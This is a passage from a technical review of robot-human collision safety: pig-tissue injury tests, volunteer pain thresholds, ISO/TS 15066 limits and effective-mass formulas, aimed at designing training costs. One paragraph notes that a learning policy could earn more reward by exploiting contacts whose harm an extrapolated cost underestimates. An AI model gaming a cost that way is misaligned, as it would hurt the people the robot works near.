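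The authors conclude that a robot can avoid open injuries below about 0.5 metres per second, and sometimes at up to 1 metre per second, depending on its effective mass. When Kirschner and colleagues converted the data to energy in 2026, the limits for the three shapes were between 0.05 and 0.09 joules. At 0.5 metres per second, those limits allow an effective mass of at most 0.4 to 0.7 kg, depending on the shape. They also summarise the clamped tests in the second 2024 study less optimistically, saying that cuts occurred easily from 0.25 metres per second.

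They also tested the database on a real arm. The arm pushed a screwdriver and an electronics breadboard into claws held against a wooden wall, and its effective mass was 1.5 or 1.9 kg depending on its posture. The screwdriver hit bone 16 times at 0.1 metres per second, and the breadboard 13 times at 0.2 metres per second. Neither caused an open injury, though the breadboard left an imprint every time. The result is encouraging, but the test was not demanding, since the screwdriver carried less than 0.01 joules, well below the lowest limit.

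### Free contact

In the second 2024 study, Kirschner and colleagues used one pendulum to represent the robot and another to represent a freely swinging arm. They used the same three shapes, with robot masses of about 3 to 9 kg and speeds from 0.25 to 2 metres per second. They struck the dew claws and the back of the pig's foot, which represents the back of the hand.

Of 720 impacts, 333 cut the skin without deeper damage and 268 left only an imprint. Cuts were much less common at lower speeds. On the lighter arm, the corner cut the skin in 54% of impacts across the full range of speeds, in 25% at up to 1 metre per second and in none at up to 0.5 metres per second. On the same arm, the wedge cut the skin in 20% of impacts across the full range and in none at up to 1 metre per second.

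The wedge and the sheet did less damage to the back of the foot than to the claws, presumably because the blow was spread over a larger area. The paper estimates that a robot able to tell a hand from a finger could in theory move up to eight times as fast, if imprints are acceptable. A cost based on these data would also have to distinguish hands from fingers, so the simulated person needs separate fingers.

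The impactor struck at a right angle in both of these experiments. The 2026 tests, also in free contact, added glancing blows. The probability of injury was 19% at an impact angle of 70 degrees and 11% at 45 degrees. The table lists the ranges tested in the three studies and the energy limits that Kirschner and colleagues derived from them. Each range of limits covers the three shapes.

| Contact | Impacts on pig tissue | Effective mass of robot | Speed | Energy limits |
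|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clamped, right angle | 351 | 0.5–8 kg | 0.2–2 m/s | 0.05–0.09 J |
| Free, right angle | 720 | 3–9 kg | 0.25–2 m/s | 0.15–0.91 J |
| Free, glancing | 1,080 | 1.4–9.5 kg | 1–2 m/s | 0.78–2.68 J |

These energies are the robot's full kinetic energy just before impact. This measure was chosen because it is the most energy that could reach the person and because a controller can limit it directly. But in free contact, it exaggerates the effect of a heavy robot. At 2 metres per second, raising the robot's effective mass from 3.2 to 9 kg increases its kinetic energy from 6.4 to about 18 joules. If the other pendulum has an effective mass of 2.6 kg and can swing away, the energy available to compress the tissue rises only from 2.9 to 4 joules. A cost based on the robot's full kinetic energy would therefore nearly triple, although the blow would be perhaps 40% worse.

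### Is free contact 5 to 20 times safer?

People often quote a factor of 5 to 20 between free and clamped contact, but they disagree about which quantity it applies to. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* states in its introduction that safe contact forces are up to 20 times higher in free contact, but its review of earlier work states that the impact speeds that cause critical skin injuries are 5 to 20 times higher. Both passages cite the pendulum study.

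That study supports neither version. Kirschner and colleagues state only that the masses and speeds causing injury were "more than double" those in the clamped tests. They advise against comparing forces between the two experiments because the sensors were different. The drop rig's sensor took 10,000 readings a second and could measure up to 24,000 newtons, while the pendulum's took 300 readings a second and had an official range of only 500 newtons.

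The factor fits energy better. In the framework's table of limits, the free-contact value for the hand is 40 times the clamped value for the wedge, 19 times for the corner and 8 times for the sheet. For the upper arm and chest, the ratios are between 4.5 and 10. Because energy grows with the square of speed, these ratios correspond to speeds only about 2 to 6 times higher for a given robot. The pendulum study used only right-angle blows, and for these the 2026 limits give lower ratios, at most about 18 for energy and 4.3 for speed, whichever shapes are compared.

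So the 5 to 20 is best read as a rough ratio of energies. A designer who took it as a ratio of speeds and multiplied a clamped speed limit by 20 in a training setup would allow 400 times the energy.

### Dead tissue, few samples and missing bruises

A thawed pig's foot is an imperfect substitute for a living hand. Heat treatment at the slaughterhouse makes pig skin tougher, and the skin can be 1 to 6 mm thick, compared with about 2.3 mm on the back of a human hand. Because of these differences, Kirschner and colleagues ran 117 more clamped impacts on chicken drumsticks, which have thinner skin, to get an idea of the range.

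The wedge cut pig skin at an average of 1,279 newtons and chicken skin at 93. The averages were 496 and 78 newtons for the corner, and 860 and 94 for the sheet. If human skin lies between pig and chicken skin, the force that cuts it is uncertain by a factor of 6 to 14, depending on the shape.

The evidence for bone is better. The sheet damaged pig bone at roughly 1,000 to 1,800 newtons. In an earlier experiment that clamped human cadaver fingers in car windows, fractures mostly began between 1,011 and 2,129 newtons, though some occurred at as little as 291. Kirschner and colleagues take this overlap as a sign that the claw is a reasonable substitute for finger bone. They discount the chicken fractures because birds have hollow bones. For skin, they argue in their 2026 paper that pig and human epidermis are similar enough in chemistry and structure to expect comparable thresholds, but they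 accept that only tests on human tissue can confirm this.

The samples for each test condition are also small. The clamped study used three fresh claws for each combination of shape, mass and speed. If all three escape injury, the true injury rate for that combination could still be as high as 63% (the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound). The researchers ran no statistical tests on the 2024 data, describe the pendulum study as exploratory and call for other laboratories to add to the database.

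Bruises are the hardest injury to identify in these tests, because a bruise is bleeding under the skin and dead tissue doesn't bleed in the same way. An imprint on a pig's foot might have been a bruise on a living person, or no injury at all, and Kirschner and colleagues say they can't tell which without tests on living subjects. More than a third of the impacts in the pendulum study are ambiguous in this way. Scoring them all as harmless would leave out what may be the most common injury. The energy-density model gives some reason for concern, since it predicts bruises from blunt impacts too weak to tear the skin. Volunteer studies of pain fill part of this gap.

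### What a cost could take from the data

The databases contain individual points with injury labels, but a training cost must be defined for every contact that the policy might cause. The simplest cost is the energy of a contact divided by the limit for its shape and type. A clamped contact at 0.3 joules with a limit of 0.05 joules would then have a cost of 6. This cost rises with severity, but the pig data don't show that the contact is six times as bad as one at the limit.

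For each shape, Kirschner and colleagues set the limit at the 5th percentile of the energies of impacts that broke the skin. This means that 5% of the recorded injuries happened at lower energies, not that 5% of contacts at that energy cause an injury. The limit therefore depends partly on which energies the researchers chose to test. In the glancing tests, the limit for the corner is 0.78 joules, but the gentlest impact they tried with it carried about 0.72. Some cuts still occurred at the lowest settings, so the real threshold may be well below the published one, and the researchers call for tests at lower energies.

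Researchers also derive different limits from the same tests. For a wedge striking a free hand at a right angle, the framework paper uses a limit of 2 joules, but the 2026 limits for free contact at a right angle are all 0.91 joules or lower. A designer who used the framework paper's limit would therefore train the robot to a standard that allows more than twice as much energy as any of those 2026 limits.

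Fitting a curve to the individual impacts would be better than copying a limit. One could, for instance, estimate the probability of an open skin injury as

$$p(E)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-a-b\ln E\big)},$$

where $E$ is the energy and $a$ and $b$ take separate values for each shape and for free and clamped contact. With 333 cuts in the pendulum study, there is probably enough data for a rough curve for skin. There isn't for tendon and bone, where the same study recorded 19 injuries across three shapes and two arm masses. The most severe classes, irreversible injury and death, don't appear in the data at all, so a designer would have to find their costs elsewhere.

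Such a curve returns a value for any input, including untested ones. The experiments stop at 2 metres per second and cover three unsharpened metal shapes on substitutes for the hand, with no kitchen knives, needles or broken glass. The framework behind the SARA shield, a safety filter that uses these thresholds, already extends them to the arm and chest on the assumption that skin there resembles a dew claw's. That may be defensible in a filter, where an engineer can choose cautious values and check them. Extrapolation is riskier in training, because a policy will earn more reward if it finds contacts whose harm the curve underestimates. Outside the tested range, a fixed speed limit or a ban on contact would be easier to justify than an extrapolated cost.

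## Volunteer studies of where pain begins

Researchers press or strike volunteers with increasing force until it hurts. The force or pressure at which pain begins is the volunteer's pain threshold. These studies cover contacts of tens to a few hundred newtons, many of which leave no mark.

### The Mainz study and the 75th percentile

*Kollaborierende Roboter* (Muttray, Melia and colleagues, 2014) reports the study behind the pressure limits in ISO/TS 15066. Researchers at the University of Mainz measured pain thresholds in about 100 adults at 29 points on the body. DGUV's *Pain threshold map*, a page by the German accident insurers who commissioned the work, describes the procedure. Cushions held the body part still while a plunger with a square, rounded face 14 mm across pressed on it. The force rose by 2 to 5 newtons per second, and the volunteer pushed a button when the pressure first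 became painful. The researchers measured each point three times and obtained about 9,000 usable values.

A standard needs a single limit for each point on the body. Behrens and Pliske (2019), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, explain that ISO/TS 15066 uses the 75th percentile of the volunteers' pain thresholds. Three quarters of the thresholds lie at or below that value, so about three in four of the people tested already felt pain at the limit, though the pain was slight. The specification aims to keep contact from going beyond the onset of pain. To do that for three people in four, the committee would have had to choose the 25th percentile.

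Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022), in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, noticed that the Mainz group published the same values as 90th percentiles in a 2014 report and as 80th percentiles in a 2019 article.

The Mainz data support only the pressure limits for slow pressing. The committee used older literature to estimate the force limits for blunt contact and all the limits for impacts. Behrens and colleagues call these limits preliminary.

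### Pressing and striking in Magdeburg

Between 2015 and 2019, the Fraunhofer Institute for Factory Operation and Automation in Magdeburg tested 112 working-age men and women to replace the preliminary limits. It collected about 29,000 measurements at 28 points. The researchers left out the neck muscle because doctors feared that a blow there could affect vital nerves, so the neck limits are estimates from other parts of the head.

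For slow pressing, the researchers used the same type of device as the Mainz group. For impacts, they swung a pendulum of about 6 or 16 kg at the volunteer. They raised its speed in steps of 0.05 metres per second, or 0.01 for the head, to at most 1.25 metres per second. Straps and cushions held the body part in place. Volunteers wore sleep masks and listened to nature sounds so that they wouldn't tense their muscles before a blow, and they said "stop" when a blow hurt slightly. The true threshold lies between the last painless blow and the first painful one, so the researchers used the midpoint.

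They tested a hard aluminium square like the Mainz plunger, which the standards call "semi-sharp", and a foam disc 30 mm across, which represents a blunt robot surface. On the back of the non-dominant hand, the average painful blow reached 88 newtons with the square and 207 with the disc.

The standards therefore use two limits, one for pressure and one for force. Behrens and Pliske describe them as a curve of allowed force against contact area. For small areas, the allowed force is the pressure limit multiplied by the area. Beyond a certain area, it stays at the force limit. Nobody knows in advance where the curve bends, so a robot has to meet both limits.

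### The Korean studies

Researchers at Kyung Hee University in South Korea ran three further studies, all on men. In *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, Park, Han and colleagues (2019) pressed a probe with the same area as the Mainz plunger against 15 points on the bodies of 90 men aged 20 to 50. The average pain threshold ranged from 65 newtons per square centimetre (N/cm²) at a nerve in the arm to 196 N/cm² on the back of the hand.

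Han, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, tested 40 men in their twenties at 29 points on the body. They recorded the load at which pain began, then kept pressing until the volunteer could no longer bear it. They described pain onset as a level at which a person would still be willing to use the robot again. On the back of the non-dominant hand, the third quartile of the load was 96 newtons for pain onset and 460 newtons for maximum bearable pain. The ISO/TS 15066 force limit there is 140 newtons, which is between the two values. The limits at most of the other points also fall between the two values measured there.

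Han, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, used a pendulum of about 13 kg to strike 37 men on the upper arm and thigh. Unlike the Fraunhofer group, they left the limb free to move. The impact speed started at 0.8 metres per second and could rise to 2. The impactors were a wedge with an edge radius of 5 mm and a cylinder with a radius of 40 mm. On the upper arm, the third quartile of the pain thresholds was 168 newtons for the wedge and 272 for the cylinder. On the thigh, it was 255 and 311. The paper's text describes the upper arm as less sensitive than the thigh, but its tables show lower thresholds for the upper arm.

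The first table compares the designs, including an eleven-person study from 2026.

| Study | Volunteers | Points | Load | Stopping point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainz, 2014 | about 100, 57% men | 29 | slow pressing | first pain |
| Fraunhofer, 2015–2019 | 112 men and women | 28 | slow pressing; pendulum, limb held | slight pain |
| Korea, 2019 | 90 men | 15 | slow pressing | 4–5 on a 10-point scale |
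| Korea, 2022 | 40 men | 29 | slow pressing | first pain, then greatest bearable pain |
| Korea, 2024 | 37 men | 2 | pendulum, limb free | first pain |
| Magdeburg, 2026 | 11 men | 6 | slow pressing, three probe sizes | slight pain |

The second table gives third quartiles for three points common to several studies. The hand values are for the non-dominant side. The ISO pressures come from the Mainz data.

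| Load and source | Forehead | Back of the hand | Thigh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, hard probe: ISO/TS 15066 | 130 N/cm² | 190 N/cm² | 250 N/cm² |
| Slow, hard probe: Fraunhofer | 110 N/cm² | 180 N/cm² | 80 N/cm² |
| Slow, hard probe: Korea, 2019 | 124 N/cm² | 234 N/cm² | 94 N/cm² |
| Slow, hard probe: Korea, 2022 | 61 N/cm² | 148 N/cm² | 71 N/cm² |
| Slow, blunt probe: ISO/TS 15066 | 130 N | 140 N | 220 N |
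| Slow, blunt probe: Fraunhofer | 100 N | 140 N | 160 N |
| Slow, blunt probe: Korea, 2022 | 111 N | 96 N | 87 N |
| Blunt impact: ISO/TS 15066 | none | 280 N | 440 N |
| Blunt impact: Fraunhofer | 130 N | 250 N | 220 N |
| Blunt impact: Korea, 2024 (cylinder) | not tested | not tested | 311 N |

The studies agree fairly well on the back of the hand. On the thigh, the Mainz pressure is about three times as high as the others. Behrens and Pliske found the same pattern at most points, especially where thick soft tissue covers the bone, and concluded that the Mainz pressures don't represent people's real pain thresholds. Their comparison group had only 11 people, but the two Korean studies of slow pressing, which tested 130 men in total, also found much lower values.

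The Mainz and Fraunhofer groups used the same kind of probe but disagreed much less about force than about pressure, which suggests that the way they measured pressure caused much of the disagreement. A thin sensor film covered most of the probe but not all of its rounded edge, so both groups estimated the missing values from neighbouring ones. Behrens and colleagues began a computer simulation to check this method but ran out of money. Until the method is checked, a cost based on peak pressure will rest on less certain data than one based on force.

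### Probe size and depth of pain

In *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain*, Lucas, Behrens and colleagues (2026) pressed aluminium squares 7, 14 and 24 mm wide against six points on the arms and hands of 11 men. At every point, the 14 mm square needed the most force to cause pain. Just above the elbow, the average threshold was 20 newtons for the 7 mm square, 64 for the 14 mm square and 32 for the 24 mm square. The drop between the two larger squares doesn't fit the curve behind the two limits, which assumes that a larger contact area never lowers the force a person can tolerate.

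Dividing those forces by each probe's area gives average pressures of about 40, 32 and 6 N/cm². Neither a fixed force nor a fixed average pressure would predict when these men felt pain.

Lucas and colleagues then repeated the tests after numbing the skin with a cream, so that most of the remaining pain came from deeper tissue. The men tolerated significantly more force from the small and large probes, but not from the medium one. For the large probe above the elbow, the threshold rose from 32 to 77 newtons. The researchers suspect a transition from loading the skin to loading deeper tissue, but can't yet explain the mechanism.

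The result needs repeating because the study had 11 volunteers, no placebo cream for comparison, and an operator who turned the crank by hand and knew which test was under way. It matters because the pressure limits are based on tests with the 14 mm square probe. If that size really is the least painful for a given force, limits from other probes could be considerably lower.

Power density, the energy delivered per unit of area and time, might account better for the impactor's shape. Behrens and Elkmann (2019), in *From Head to Toe*, present two filmed pendulum blows at about 1 metre per second with about 16.5 kg. One produced 928 newtons but a peak pressure of only 80 N/cm², and the volunteer rated the pain 3. The other produced about a third of the force, 292 newtons, but a peak pressure of 366 N/cm², and the pain rating was slightly higher, at 4. In their data, only power density gave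 thresholds that didn't depend on the impactor's shape. This finding is preliminary and comes from a small pilot study. Using power density would also require a simulator to model both the contact area and the timing of the blow.

### From thresholds to a probability of pain

A single limit is enough for a pass-or-fail test, which is how one robot-bathing benchmark uses pain data, but a graded cost needs the whole distribution of pain thresholds. If 30% of people have a threshold below 80 newtons, a contact of 80 newtons will hurt about 30% of people. The cumulative distribution of thresholds therefore gives the probability of pain at each force.

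Behrens and colleagues fitted such curves to the Fraunhofer data and found that a log-logistic distribution matched most of them best:

$$p(F)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\left(-\dfrac{\ln F-\mu}{s}\right)},\qquad \mu=\beta_0+\beta_1 x .$$

Here $F$ is the peak force in newtons, and $e^{\mu}$ is the median threshold. $s$ describes how much people's thresholds differ, so a small $s$ makes the curve steep. The term $\beta_1 x$ adjusts for sex, where $x$ is the share of men in the group. At points where sex made no clear difference, $\beta_1$ is zero.

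For slow, blunt pressing on the back of the hand, $\mu=4.67$ and $s=0.28$. The median threshold is therefore $e^{4.67}$, or about 107 newtons. To find the probability of pain at 140 newtons, the force limit in ISO/TS 15066:

- The logarithm of 140 is 4.94, which is 0.27 above $\mu$.
- Dividing by 0.28 gives 0.97.
- The probability is $1/(1+e^{-0.97})$, or about 73%.

On the same curve, 58 newtons would hurt 10% of people and 197 newtons would hurt 90%. For a brief blow to the same spot, $\mu=5.25$ and $s=0.26$, and 140 newtons would hurt only about 23% of people. A cost based on these curves would distinguish a light touch from a firm push, and a push from a blow of the same peak force.

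The curve flattens at high forces. Pressing with 300 newtons hurts about 98% of people, so doubling the force to 600 could add only 2 percentage points to the cost, even though it might crush a hand rather than just hurt it. The Korean data on the greatest bearable pain could extend the scale upwards, but beyond that a designer would need injury data.

The curve also describes a population rather than one person. In the 2026 study, repeated measurements on the same man at the same point typically varied by about 14%. The Fraunhofer thresholds for slow pressing on the back of the hand varied more between people, with a standard deviation equal to 44% of their average. Most of the gradual rise in the curve therefore comes from differences between people. Someone with a threshold of 50 newtons will nearly always feel pain at 80 newtons, although the curve gives a probability of only about 26%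 at that force.

### Doubling the limits for impacts

ISO/TS 15066 sets most of its impact limits at twice its limits for slow pressing. The Fraunhofer tests support higher limits for impacts, since blows needed more force than pressing to cause pain, but they don't support using the same factor for every body part. In the 2022 analysis, the ratio of impact to pressing thresholds for blunt contact averaged 1.8 and ranged from 1.1 to 2.7, depending on the body part. For pressure, it averaged 2.8 and ranged from 1.4 to 5.6.

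The factor of two is too high for much of the body. In the limits proposed by Behrens and Pliske, the ratio for force is below 2 at 17 of the 28 points tested, including the thigh, the upper arm and the breastbone. The ratio is above 2 at the fingertips and palms, so a factor of two is somewhat too low there.

Errors in the limit for slow pressing and in the factor that converts it to an impact limit can also compound. For the deltoid muscle of the upper arm, the specification allows 150 newtons of slow pressing and doubles that to 300 for an impact. The Fraunhofer group measured third quartiles of about 100 newtons for pressing and 130 for impact. A 300-newton blow would hurt about 99% of a workforce that is 70% male, according to the group's curve.

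The 2024 Korean tests conflict less with the specification. The quartiles that Han and colleagues report for the upper arm imply that 300 newtons would hurt about 84% of young men with the cylinder and, again, about 99% with the wedge. The two research groups used different impactors, and one held the arm still while the other left it free. Sex explains only part of the gap between their results, because the Fraunhofer model predicts a third quartile of roughly 140 newtons for an all-male group, only about half the Korean value for the cylinder.

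A simulator can distinguish a push from a blow by tracking force over time, so a designer could use the separate curves for pressing and impact instead of a general factor, at least at the points tested. The standards also convert the force limits into energy and speed, which adds further assumptions.

### Who took part and what they called pain

All of these studies excluded people with relevant health problems. None included children, and the Fraunhofer group accepted nobody over 67. A home robot will be around people from all three excluded groups.

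The Korean studies and the 2026 study also left out women. Their thresholds are therefore probably too high for a mixed population, since the Fraunhofer data show lower thresholds for women at many points. For slow, blunt pressing on the deltoid, men's thresholds were about 50% higher than women's. Behrens and colleagues propose a limit of 97 newtons for that contact, again for a workforce that is 70% male. By their model, a contact at that limit would hurt about 66% of men and 87% of women.

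Evidence on age is mixed. Park and colleagues found that men over 30 had higher pain thresholds than younger men, by 3% to 33% depending on the point tested. Lucas and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which older people were more sensitive. Park's oldest volunteers were 50, so the results may not conflict, but they give little guidance for a robot that works with elderly people.

The volunteers also had to decide what counted as pain, and their instructions differed between studies. In the 2026 study, the threshold was level 1 on a numerical pain scale. Park and colleagues set it at 4 to 5 out of 10, which they explained to the men as half the peak pain of shutting a toe in a door. A threshold from one study therefore can't simply replace one from another, even if both are called the onset of pain.

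Laboratory conditions may shift the results too. In the pressing tests, volunteers knew that pain was coming and could stop the machine at once. A worker whom a robot hits without warning neither expects the pain nor can stop the robot at once. Expecting pain could make people stop the test early, while feeling in control could help them tolerate more. The studies don't show which effect is stronger. Behrens and colleagues acknowledge that emotional factors can change pain thresholds and that some volunteers may have stopped too early or too late.

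Even within one study, readings for slow, blunt pressing on the back of the non-dominant hand ranged from 21 to 263 newtons. The limits apply strictly to the tested points, because sensitivity can change over a short distance on the skin. A simulator that assigns one curve to the whole forearm extrapolates from a few points.

### Does pain come before injury?

The usual reply to these objections is that pain comes before injury. If a limit keeps most contacts near the point where pain begins, errors in the threshold should cause extra discomfort, not broken bones. Behrens and colleagues support this with early findings that bruising or swelling begins at about three times the pain limits. They expect limits based on pain to make robots slow, and they call for debate on whether future standards should allow higher limits.

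The skin examinations fit this view. None of the 112 Fraunhofer volunteers had a visible injury. Park and colleagues took 4,050 photographs and found mostly dents and redness, with four scratches. The marks usually faded within hours. Han and colleagues pressed on the men until they could bear no more, and doctors still judged that nobody needed treatment. Han and colleagues therefore propose basing limits on the most pain people can bear, so that robots can work faster. According to their paper's text, no skin reaction reached grade 3 on their scale, but the captions of two example photographs describe grade 3 reactions, including purpura, a patch of bleeding under the skin.

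Less evidence supports the factor of three than the pain thresholds. The Fraunhofer pilot study of injury had groups of 14, 4 and 3 volunteers and covered only the arm and the back of the hand. The researchers struck each volunteer with increasing force, waiting more than a week between impacts, until a bruise or swelling appeared. Behrens and Elkmann note that examining the skin by eye missed injuries and MRI scans were more reliable. The large pain studies looked for damage by eye or in photographs, so they could have missed some too. The same slides also state that pain thresholds exceed injury thresholds, the reverse of the 2022 paper. This may be a mistake, but Lucas and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the link between the onset of pain and the onset of injury was still not fully explained.

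The reply is still reasonable for blunt contact with healthy adults. The skin examinations in Germany and Korea support it, and even an injury threshold at twice the pain limit would leave some margin. But the reply doesn't extend to sharp objects. ISO/TS 15066 forbids sharp surfaces on these robots, and the volunteer studies used rounded probes, so they can't show whether a person would feel pain before a screwdriver or a metal edge broke the skin.

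## The transferred-energy limit in the robot safety standards

Pain studies give limits in newtons, but a controller sets the arm's speed rather than the force of a blow. At a given speed, the force depends on the masses involved and the stiffness of the body part. ISO/TS 15066 therefore converts each force limit into a limit on transferred energy, and then into a maximum speed. Transferred energy is the kinetic energy that goes into deforming the body part up to the moment of greatest compression.

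### From a force limit to a speed limit

Zanella and colleagues derive the conversion from the same model that explained the head impacts, two masses with a spring between them. A robot with effective mass $m_R$ moves at speed $v$ towards a resting body part with effective mass $m_H$. The spring represents the tissue and has stiffness $k$.

On contact the spring starts to compress, which slows the robot and speeds up the body part. Compression is greatest when both move at the same speed, $v_*$. No outside force acts on the pair, so its momentum stays the same:

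$$m_R v=(m_R+m_H)\,v_* .$$

At that moment the two masses together have less kinetic energy than the robot had before contact. The spring holds the difference:

$$\Delta K=\tfrac12 m_R v^2-\tfrac12 (m_R+m_H)\,v_*^2=\tfrac12\,\mu v^2,\qquad \mu=\frac{m_R m_H}{m_R+m_H}.$$

The quantity $\mu$ is called the reduced mass and is always smaller than either of the two masses. A spring that pushes back with force $F$ stores $F^2/2k$, so a force limit $F_{\max}$ implies an energy limit:

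$$E_{\max}=\frac{F_{\max}^2}{2k}.$$

Setting $\Delta K$ equal to $E_{\max}$ gives the maximum approach speed:

$$v_{\max}=\frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}}.$$

If the person is moving too, $v$ is the relative speed.

### What the 2025 standard took over

ISO 10218-2:2025, the standard for industrial robot installations, absorbed most of ISO/TS 15066. BSI's *Robotics* (2025), the British edition, lists the limits for quasi-static and transient contact as Annex M. The annex is "informative", ISO's term for material that gives guidance but sets no requirements. Zanella and colleagues report that the limits and the method were carried over from ISO/TS 15066 unchanged. ISO wrote in 2016 that it expected the values to evolve, but the German and Korean pain studies have not yet changed them.

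The new standard also avoids the term "collaborative robot". Only a complete application, including the tool, workpiece and task, can qualify as collaborative, which is consistent with the evidence on impactor shape.

The standard covers workplaces where the people near the robot are working adults. It excludes household products, healthcare and service robots that the public can reach. A designer who uses its limits to train a home robot is applying them outside their scope.

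### A 5 kg robot and a hand

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction Through Variable Impedance Control Based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces the specification's constants. For hands and fingers, the force limit is 140 newtons, the stiffness is 75 newtons per millimetre and the effective mass is 0.6 kg. The force limit for transient contact is twice as high, at 280 newtons.

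Suppose the robot has an effective mass of 5 kg and the hand is free to move:

- The reduced mass is $5\times0.6/5.6\approx0.54$ kg.
- The energy limit is $280^2/(2\times75{,}000)\approx0.52$ joules.
- The maximum speed is $280/\sqrt{0.54\times75{,}000}\approx1.4$ metres per second.

If a table holds the hand in place, the hand can't recoil, so $m_H$ is effectively infinite and the reduced mass is the robot's full 5 kg. With the quasi-static force limit of 140 newtons, the energy limit falls to 0.13 joules and the maximum speed to 0.23 metres per second.

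The allowed speed for free contact is about six times as high as for a clamped hand. The force limit is twice as high, which doubles the speed, and the reduced mass is about one ninth as large, which triples it, because speed varies with the inverse square root of mass. At 1.4 metres per second the robot carries 4.9 joules. Only 0.52 joules of that compress a free hand before it is moving as fast as the robot, while a clamped hand has to absorb all 4.9 joules.

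The gap is much smaller for heavier body parts. The table applies the same calculation, with the specification's constants, to a 5 kg robot.

| Body part | Effective mass | Slow force limit | Maximum speed, free | Maximum speed, clamped | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 4.4 kg | 65 N | 0.16 m/s | 0.11 m/s | 1.5 |
| Chest | 40 kg | 140 N | 0.84 m/s | 0.40 m/s | 2.1 |
| Upper arm | 3 kg | 150 N | 1.26 m/s | 0.39 m/s | 3.3 |
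| Hand | 0.6 kg | 140 N | 1.40 m/s | 0.23 m/s | 6.1 |
| Thigh | 75 kg | 220 N | 0.91 m/s | 0.44 m/s | 2.1 |

The speeds for free contact use twice the slow force limit, except for the face, where the specification allows no increase.

A brief blow to a braced hand falls between the two cases. If the hand's mass is treated as infinite but the transient limit still applies, the maximum speed is 0.46 metres per second. Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues use this combination in *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020) for impacts that don't end in clamping. They drove a UR10e arm down onto a fixed force sensor, and the arm never clamped the sensor after hitting it.

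According to Zanella and colleagues, the specification lowers the force limit for a clamped hand but leaves the hand's mass at 0.6 kg in its formula. For the 5 kg robot, this allows a speed of 0.70 metres per second, at which a truly immobile hand would experience about 430 newtons, three times the limit. Kirschner and colleagues, however, find no formula in the specification for this case and conclude that the force has to be measured. Either way, a designer who copies the formula into a cost function needs to add the clamped case.

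### The robot's effective mass

The 5 kg in the example stands for a quantity that changes as the arm moves. To calculate it, imagine pushing on the contact point with a force of 1 newton in the direction $u$ and measuring how fast that point accelerates. The effective mass is the force divided by the acceleration:

$$m_u(q)=\left(u^{\mathsf T}J(q)\,M(q)^{-1}J(q)^{\mathsf T}u\right)^{-1}.$$

Here $q$ is the set of joint angles. The Jacobian $J$ converts joint speeds into the velocity of the contact point, and the inertia matrix $M$ describes how strongly the joints resist acceleration. In the product, read from right to left, $J^{\mathsf T}u$ gives the torques the push produces at the joints, $M^{-1}$ converts them into joint accelerations, and $u^{\mathsf T}J$ converts those into the acceleration of the contact point along $u$.

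ISO/TS 15066 replaces this with a simple rule, half the mass of the robot's moving parts plus the payload:

$$m_R=\frac{M_{\text{total}}}{2}+m_{\text{load}} .$$

Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi describe the rule as conservative, as do Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi (2023) in *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint*. Zanella and colleagues point out that the rule can overstate the mass, which makes the robot move more slowly than it needs to, or understate it, in which case the robot may exceed the force limit.

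A uniform 6 kg rod that pivots at one end shows both errors. The rule always gives an effective mass of 3 kg. For a sideways blow, the exact formula gives 2 kg at the tip and 8 kg at the middle. For a blow along its length, the rod can't yield, so its effective mass is infinite. A real arm has more joints, but it can also hit someone with its elbow or when nearly outstretched.

Measurements by Svarny and colleagues show that the specification's formula can either underestimate or overestimate the force of impacts from real robots. They recorded more than 400 impacts per robot and found that the force could more than double from one part of the workspace to another. The UR10e's moving parts weigh about 30 kg, so the formula gives 318 newtons for an impact at 0.3 metres per second with an immobile hand, anywhere in the workspace. For points 14 cm above the robot's base, the curve they fitted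 to their data gives about 390 newtons at 70 cm from the base and 280 newtons at 88 cm. The robot's reaction to the collision also affects these forces, so mass alone doesn't explain the difference.

The rule seems cautious on average. Zanella and colleagues calculated effective masses for a Franka Emika Panda arm throughout its workspace and in 20 directions. The rule's fixed 5.5 kg reduced the speed limit to 57% of the average for the chest, but only to 90% for the hand. A hand is so light that its mass mostly determines the reduced mass, so errors in the robot's mass matter less.

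The exact formula for effective mass needs an accurate inertia matrix, which engineers often lack. Kirschner and colleagues found reliable manufacturer data on link masses for only one of the four robots they tested. A simulator always has a complete inertia matrix, and computing the effective mass from it takes little time. But the result is only as accurate as the simulator's model of the robot, and a policy that learns to use postures with low effective mass will depend on that accuracy.

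### The whole kinetic energy or only the transferred part

Benzi and colleagues cap the robot's total kinetic energy at $F_{\max}^2/2k$. Zanella and colleagues object that this treats every body part as immobile. For the free hand and the 5 kg robot, the cap lowers the maximum speed from 1.4 to 0.46 metres per second. For the chest, the reduction is only about 6%, because a 40 kg mass hardly moves when hit.

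A cap on the whole kinetic energy makes sense in a safety filter that can't detect whether a hand is braced against something. If the robot moved at 1.4 metres per second and the hand were clamped, the force would be about 860 newtons. A simulator's state includes any object behind the hand, so a training cost can use the transferred energy instead. Using the whole kinetic energy would also penalise an arm for moving quickly away from a person.

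But the energy transferred at first contact can be a poor measure of the danger from a heavy machine. If a 1,000 kg machine replaced the 5 kg robot at the same speed, the energy transferred to a free hand would rise by only 12%. What the machine did next would matter far more than the first contact, so a cost on transferred energy has to cover the whole contact, including any later clamping or fall.

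### Elastic and inelastic collisions

ISO/TS 15066 derives its limit by comparing the kinetic energy before and after a fully inelastic collision, in which the two bodies stay together. Benzi and colleagues argue that this assumption is too strict because most real collisions fall between sticking together and bouncing apart.

Zanella and colleagues reply that the limit doesn't depend on assuming an inelastic collision. The force is greatest when the tissue is most compressed, and at that moment both bodies move at the same speed, whether or not they later bounce apart. Even a perfectly elastic collision, which loses no energy overall, compresses the hand before the bodies separate. Within the spring model they are right, so a designer can't justify a higher speed by arguing that real collisions are partly elastic.

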